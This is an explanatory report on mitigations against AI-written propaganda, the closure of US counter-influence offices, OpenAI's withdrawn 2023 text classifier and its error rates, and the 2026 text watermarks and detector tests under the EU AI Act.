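A stronger pattern would be detectable in shorter texts, but propagandists might spot and remove it. Goldstein and colleagues therefore thought that single social media posts would probably remain impossible to attribute, while large batches might be traceable, though they did not know how large a batch would have to be. An investigator would also need to know which posts belonged together, because adding human-written posts weakens the pattern. Platforms are better placed than AI companies to identify related posts, so detection at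 this scale would probably require platforms to cooperate too.

Making models detectable would also require almost every developer to take part, since propagandists could switch to a model without the pattern. Goldstein and colleagues thought the impact would be large and the downsides few if most developers took part and the detector rarely flagged human writing.

Their pessimism about short posts applies only to methods that rely on the text alone. OpenAI could identify individual Rybar tweets because it had its own records of what ChatGPT had written.

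### Conclusions and their use to policymakers

Goldstein and colleagues found no measure that was technically feasible, politically practical, safe from side effects and highly effective. They concluded that defenders would need to combine several, and that many would work only if AI companies, platforms and governments cooperated in new ways.

The researchers also warned that reducing the supply of propaganda is only a partial solution while people still want it. Sharing a false story may be fun or win someone status within a political group, and checking facts takes time and can be boring. Yet only two of the 14 mitigations, media literacy and AI tools for readers, address the audience directly.

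The report endorses none of the measures, which limits its use to policymakers. It gives no scores or costs and does not identify which measures are worth trying. A legislator with money for one programme could not learn from it whether to fund media literacy or protect public consultations. It also leaves open whether governments should force companies to act. The framework excludes attempts to change propagandists' intentions, such as by threatening retaliation, although this is mainly a job for governments.

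Some of this caution was reasonable, because in January 2023 there was little evidence on how well most of the measures would work against language models, and a ranking would have been largely guesswork. Readers can still use the report's tests to expose weak policies, for example by asking what happens if one large developer refuses to take part, but the tests are less useful for choosing between good policies.

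Goldstein and colleagues called the American response to influence operations "fractured" and urged policymakers to consider stronger mechanisms and incentives for cooperation.

### Cooperation in the United States since 2023

Several of the American institutions that might have supported this cooperation have since shrunk or closed. In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the lab, one of the three institutions behind the January 2023 report, was winding down and would stop studying elections. Its founding director had stepped down, and Stanford had not renewed the contract of the lab's research director, Renée DiResta, one of the report's six authors.

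Conservative groups had sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, alleging that they colluded with the federal government to censor speech. House Republicans had also demanded documents. Michigan Public (2024) reports that such lawsuits and demands cost Stanford and other institutions millions of dollars in legal fees. The Washington Times reports that free-speech advocates welcomed the Observatory's apparent end because they believed it had promoted widespread censorship.

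In a statement, the Stanford Internet Observatory denied that Stanford had shut it down or dismantled it because of outside pressure. It said that its founding grants were running out and that work on child safety and other online harms would continue under new leadership. It also criticised the lawsuits and congressional investigations for discouraging legitimate research. Both explanations could be partly right, since expensive legal disputes may deter donors.

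The federal government cut its own work on foreign influence the following year. On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. CyberScoop (2025) reports that Bondi wanted to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and prevent prosecutors from abusing their powers. Susannah Goodman of the campaign group Common Cause called the decision a "terrible mistake", according to VOA (2025).

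On 16 April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation. KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation* reports that Rubio accused the office of censorship and wasting money, while Democrats said closing it would help Russia and China. The office had replaced the Global Engagement Center, which shut under President Biden in December 2024 after Congress did not extend its mandate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025) calls the older centre "an un-American assault on free speech". Issue One, a campaign group, argued that both parties should support stopping foreign disinformation.

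In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that other intelligence units would absorb the work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Her office, ODNI, called the centre redundant in a fact sheet because other units already monitored foreign attempts to influence Americans. The Journal reports that Gabbard also accused the previous administration of using the centre to justify suppressing free speech. Emerson Brooking, who studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council, disputed that the centre was redundant and said Gabbard was ending it "in all but name". Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls the centre the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference of this kind.

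Goldstein and colleagues had partly anticipated the dispute over free speech. They listed censorship and politicisation among the risks of several measures. But when they assessed cooperation between platforms and AI companies, they named only one specific danger, that inaccurate detection might flag the wrong accounts.

Whether the closed offices were redundant depends on how well others have taken over their work. Some of it continues. *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritize protecting elections. But in October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening before the midterm elections.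 AI companies can still work with one another and with platforms, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2024, but they cannot replace the intelligence that governments collect about who is behind a campaign.

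## The AI text classifier: its design, its errors and its withdrawal

According to the disinformation report, it was doubtful that anyone could attribute a single short post from its wording alone. Twenty days after the report was published, OpenAI released a classifier that relied only on a text's wording. The web tool did not accept texts shorter than 1,000 characters, roughly 150 to 250 words, so it could not check most social media posts.

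### How OpenAI built it

The classifier was a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to separate human writing from AI writing. OpenAI began with texts that it believed people had written. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*, these came from Wikipedia, from a 2019 collection of web text, and from answers that people had written to help train InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI split each text into a prompt and a response. It then collected responses to the same prompts from a range of language models, including its own and other organisations' models.

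OpenAI trained the classifier on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. Without the pairing, the classifier could have learned to separate the texts by subject instead of by how they were written, for example if the human texts were mostly about football and the AI texts mostly about cooking. The AI texts came from several developers' models, which made the classifier less likely to learn the quirks of only one. OpenAI had trained its 2019 detector only on GPT-2's output.

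For each new text, the classifier produced a score between 0 and 1, which the web tool turned into one of five labels. OpenAI tested it on a "challenge set" of English texts, with these results:

| Label | Score | Human texts given this label | AI texts given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely to be AI-generated | Below 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Unlikely to be AI-generated | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
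| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% |
| Possibly AI-generated | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% |
| Likely AI-generated | Above 0.98 | 9% | 26% |

OpenAI set a very high threshold for the "likely" label to limit false accusations, and counted only that label as a flag. The classifier therefore flagged 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones. Counting "possibly" as well would have raised those figures to 54% and 30%.

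### Familiar and unfamiliar texts

Both rates depend on the threshold OpenAI chose, but AUC ("area under the curve") does not. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The new classifier had an AUC of 0.97 on validation texts, which resembled its training data, and 0.66 on the challenge set. OpenAI's older detector scored 0.95 and 0.43. It therefore did slightly worse than guessing on the challenge set, rating human texts as more machine-like than AI texts more often than not.

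The gap suggests that many of the patterns the classifier had learned held only for the kinds of text it was trained on. Publishing only the first figure would have made the classifier look nearly perfect. It also did worse on text from larger language models, which suggested it would become less accurate as developers made their models larger.

### What a flag was worth

In the earlier example, AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays. At the challenge-set rates, the classifier would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 student essays. Only about 24% of the 107 flags would be correct, and the classifier would miss 74 AI essays.

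If AI wrote 500 of the essays, the classifier flags 130 of those and 45 of the students' own, so about 74% of the flags are right. In general, if a is the share of essays that AI wrote, the share of flags that are right is:

0.26a / (0.26a + 0.09(1 − a))

A flagged text is more likely than not to be AI-written only when AI wrote more than about 26% of the texts being checked. A teacher therefore needs a rough idea of how many students used AI before knowing how seriously to take a flag.

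Real essays may also differ from the challenge set. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had not tested the classifier on student essays, disinformation campaigns, chat transcripts or text that people and AI had written together. When OpenAI announced the tool, the first two uses it listed were detecting disinformation campaigns and academic cheating.

### The six limitations

OpenAI listed six limitations in its post. The classifier was very unreliable on short texts, because they contain little evidence either way. It sometimes labelled human writing as AI-written with great confidence. It could only judge how closely a text resembled AI writing, and some human writing resembles it too. It did much worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on computer code, probably because it had been trained mainly on English prose.

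The fourth limitation was predictable text. A correct list of the first 1,000 prime numbers is the same whether a person or a machine wrote it, so nobody can tell which did. The fifth was editing, which changes the wording that the classifier relies on. OpenAI could retrain the classifier on examples that had fooled it, but did not know whether detection would have the advantage in the long run. The web tool showed only labels and the model was kept private, but OpenAI acknowledged that people could still use the site to work out how to avoid detection.

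The last limitation was that the classifier could be poorly calibrated on text very different from its training data. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, but on such text this one was sometimes extremely confident and wrong. A high score therefore did not reliably measure the chance that AI had written an essay.

### Independent tests

Weber-Wulff et al. (2023) tested 14 detectors, including OpenAI's classifier, on 54 texts whose origin they knew. They or a collaborator had written the human texts, which they kept off the internet so that no model could have trained on them. They counted "likely" as correct for AI text and "very unlikely" as correct for human text.

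| Type of text | Fully correct answers from OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|
| Written by people in English | 9 of 9 |
| Written by people in other languages, then machine-translated | 8 of 9 |
| Written by ChatGPT, unedited | 9 of 18 |
| Written by ChatGPT, then edited by a person | 2 of 9 |
| Written by ChatGPT, then reworded by software | 1 of 9 |

The classifier got 54% right, or 70% if "possibly" and "unlikely" also count as correct. The 54% score tied it with GPTZero for eighth place. OpenAI's 2019 detector came third with 72%, even though it had never trained on ChatGPT text. OpenAI had called the new classifier significantly more reliable on text from recent models. The test used only 54 texts, too few to refute that claim, but the results do not support it. Weber-Wulff et al. concluded that the tools in general were "neither accurate nor reliable" and leaned towards calling text human.

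The classifier labelled 17 of these 18 human texts "very unlikely" to be AI-generated, compared with 5% of the human texts in OpenAI's challenge set. The length of the researchers' texts, about 10,000 characters each, probably helped. The false positive rate may therefore be lower than 9% for some kinds of writing and higher for others.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-written.

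The likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words, which makes their prose more predictable and so scores as more machine-like. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the word choices in the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%. The 61% is an average, not an error rate for OpenAI's classifier, and the samples were small. But a teacher who relied on such tools could accuse mainly students still learning English.

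### Whether OpenAI should have released it

OpenAI released the classifier to learn whether imperfect detectors were useful. It published the error rates and warned people not to rely on the tool alone. Teachers were already using OpenAI's 2019 detector.

An imperfect detector can also help estimate how many texts in a collection AI wrote. Suppose the classifier flags 12.4% of 10,000 news articles. If it flags 26% of AI-written articles and 9% of human-written ones, AI wrote about 20% of the collection, because 26% of 2,000 plus 9% of 8,000 is 1,240. A disinformation researcher could use this estimate without knowing which articles AI wrote, although it would be wrong if those rates were different for news.

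Schools, however, mostly wanted to judge individual students. A label comes without reasons, so a student has little to argue against. Liang and colleagues strongly cautioned against using detectors to evaluate students at all, particularly non-native speakers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also doubted the long-term value of detectors and suggested that they might have a half-life of only a few months, according to The Decoder.

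OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing the classifier as a research tool. The case for offering it as a free website was much weaker, because schools were looking for a way to catch cheating at the time and OpenAI could not control how teachers used the labels.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI announced the withdrawal in July 2023, less than six months after the release, in a note added to the January post. The news site Decrypt noticed the note, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT detectors still have trouble separating human and AI-generated texts* (2023). OpenAI gave low accuracy as its reason, but The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* pointed out that OpenAI had known about the low accuracy from the start. OpenAI gave no new accuracy figures, so it is unclear what changed its mind.

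OpenAI wrote in the note that it was researching better provenance techniques for text. It made a firmer promise about audio and visual content, committing to "develop and deploy" ways for users to tell whether AI had made it. According to The Decoder, this probably referred to a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the White House.

OpenAI began attaching signed provenance records to images in 2024. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company added invisible watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, along with a public tool for checking both.

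Text detection took longer, although OpenAI apparently had a method. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had been ready to release a text watermark and a matching detector for about a year. That would mean they were ready around the time OpenAI withdrew the classifier. The company was divided over releasing them, partly because some users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text.

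### The EU rule and how watermarks work

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act forced the decision by requiring companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. A later regulation gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, announced its watermark on 14 August. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the idea with a sentence about the weather that could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". A model normally picks between such words using a random number. Claude instead uses a secret key and the preceding few words, so software with the key can later check whether a text's word choices fit the key. Anthropic adapted the method from Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text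 and traces the general approach to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, who later co-wrote OpenAI's classifier post.

OpenAI announced its own version, textGrain, on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. At each step, OpenAI prepares several adjusted sets of the model's word likelihoods, which average to the original set. The secret key selects one set, and the model then chooses a word from it at random.

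Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. One version might favour "grey" by 70 to 30, and another might favour "overcast" by the same margin. Readers would not notice, because both words would still appear equally often over many texts. But software with the key could identify the favoured word each time. Across 100 such choices, a watermarked text would contain the favoured word about 70 times, and a text without the watermark about 50 times.

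A classifier checks text for patterns that AI models happen to produce, while a watermark detector checks for one that the developer added. In principle, watermarks are therefore fairer to people who write plain English, since their prose is no more likely than anyone else's to match a secret key by chance. But a watermark detector can identify only text from models that use its key, whereas anyone can try a classifier on text from any model.

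### How well textGrain works

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's test results at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology text, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of passages twice as long. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing.

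OpenAI also tested all 24 official EU languages and found detection rates from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, again at a false positive rate of 1%. It then strengthened the watermark in languages where the rate was below 60%. Editing, paraphrasing and translation weaken the watermark in any language.

Even so, a positive result would be much stronger evidence than a flag from the 2023 classifier. If 100 of 1,000 essays were unedited, watermarked ChatGPT text and the detector found 95 of them, it would wrongly flag about nine of the other 900. About 91% of its flags would be right, compared with 24% for the classifier. A negative result would be much weaker evidence than a positive one, because the student could have used a model without a watermark. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns developers not to treat a failure to detect its signals as proof that a person made something.

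Teachers cannot use the detector, however, because OpenAI restricts it to approved organisations, such as universities that study text provenance. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. In August, Anthropic said it would soon offer a detection service for Claude's watermark. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

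The watermark will also miss much of the kind of propaganda that OpenAI has exposed. OpenAI adds it by default only in the EU, and only to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, while most of the exposed campaigns came from outside the EU. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere, but a propagandist has no reason to. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, does not require watermarks on texts shorter than 200 tokens, which exempts most social media posts. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region.

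### Detectors in 2026

Classifiers have improved greatly since OpenAI withdrew its own. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Humans wrote 495 of them, all fiction, blog posts or scientific writing from before 2022. Three leading AI models wrote the rest, first in imitation of a particular author and then on the same topic from a short, simple prompt.

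| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed, simple prompt | AI texts missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

All three detectors missed imitations of scientific writing most often, at rates of 24% to 29%. Most of Originality.ai's false positives were fiction, and it flagged 10% of the human-written fiction passages.

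The human authors were well-known writers, so the test does not show whether detectors are still unfair to students or people learning English. Epoch AI also did not test text that people had edited or run through paraphrasing software, which most detectors had failed to detect in 2023.

Alexios Mantzarlis, a specialist in online misinformation, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram was probably "a pretty solid tool" at scale but that he was "extremely worried" about people using it in individual cases. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 495 human passages, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or about five wrongly flagged essays in every 900.
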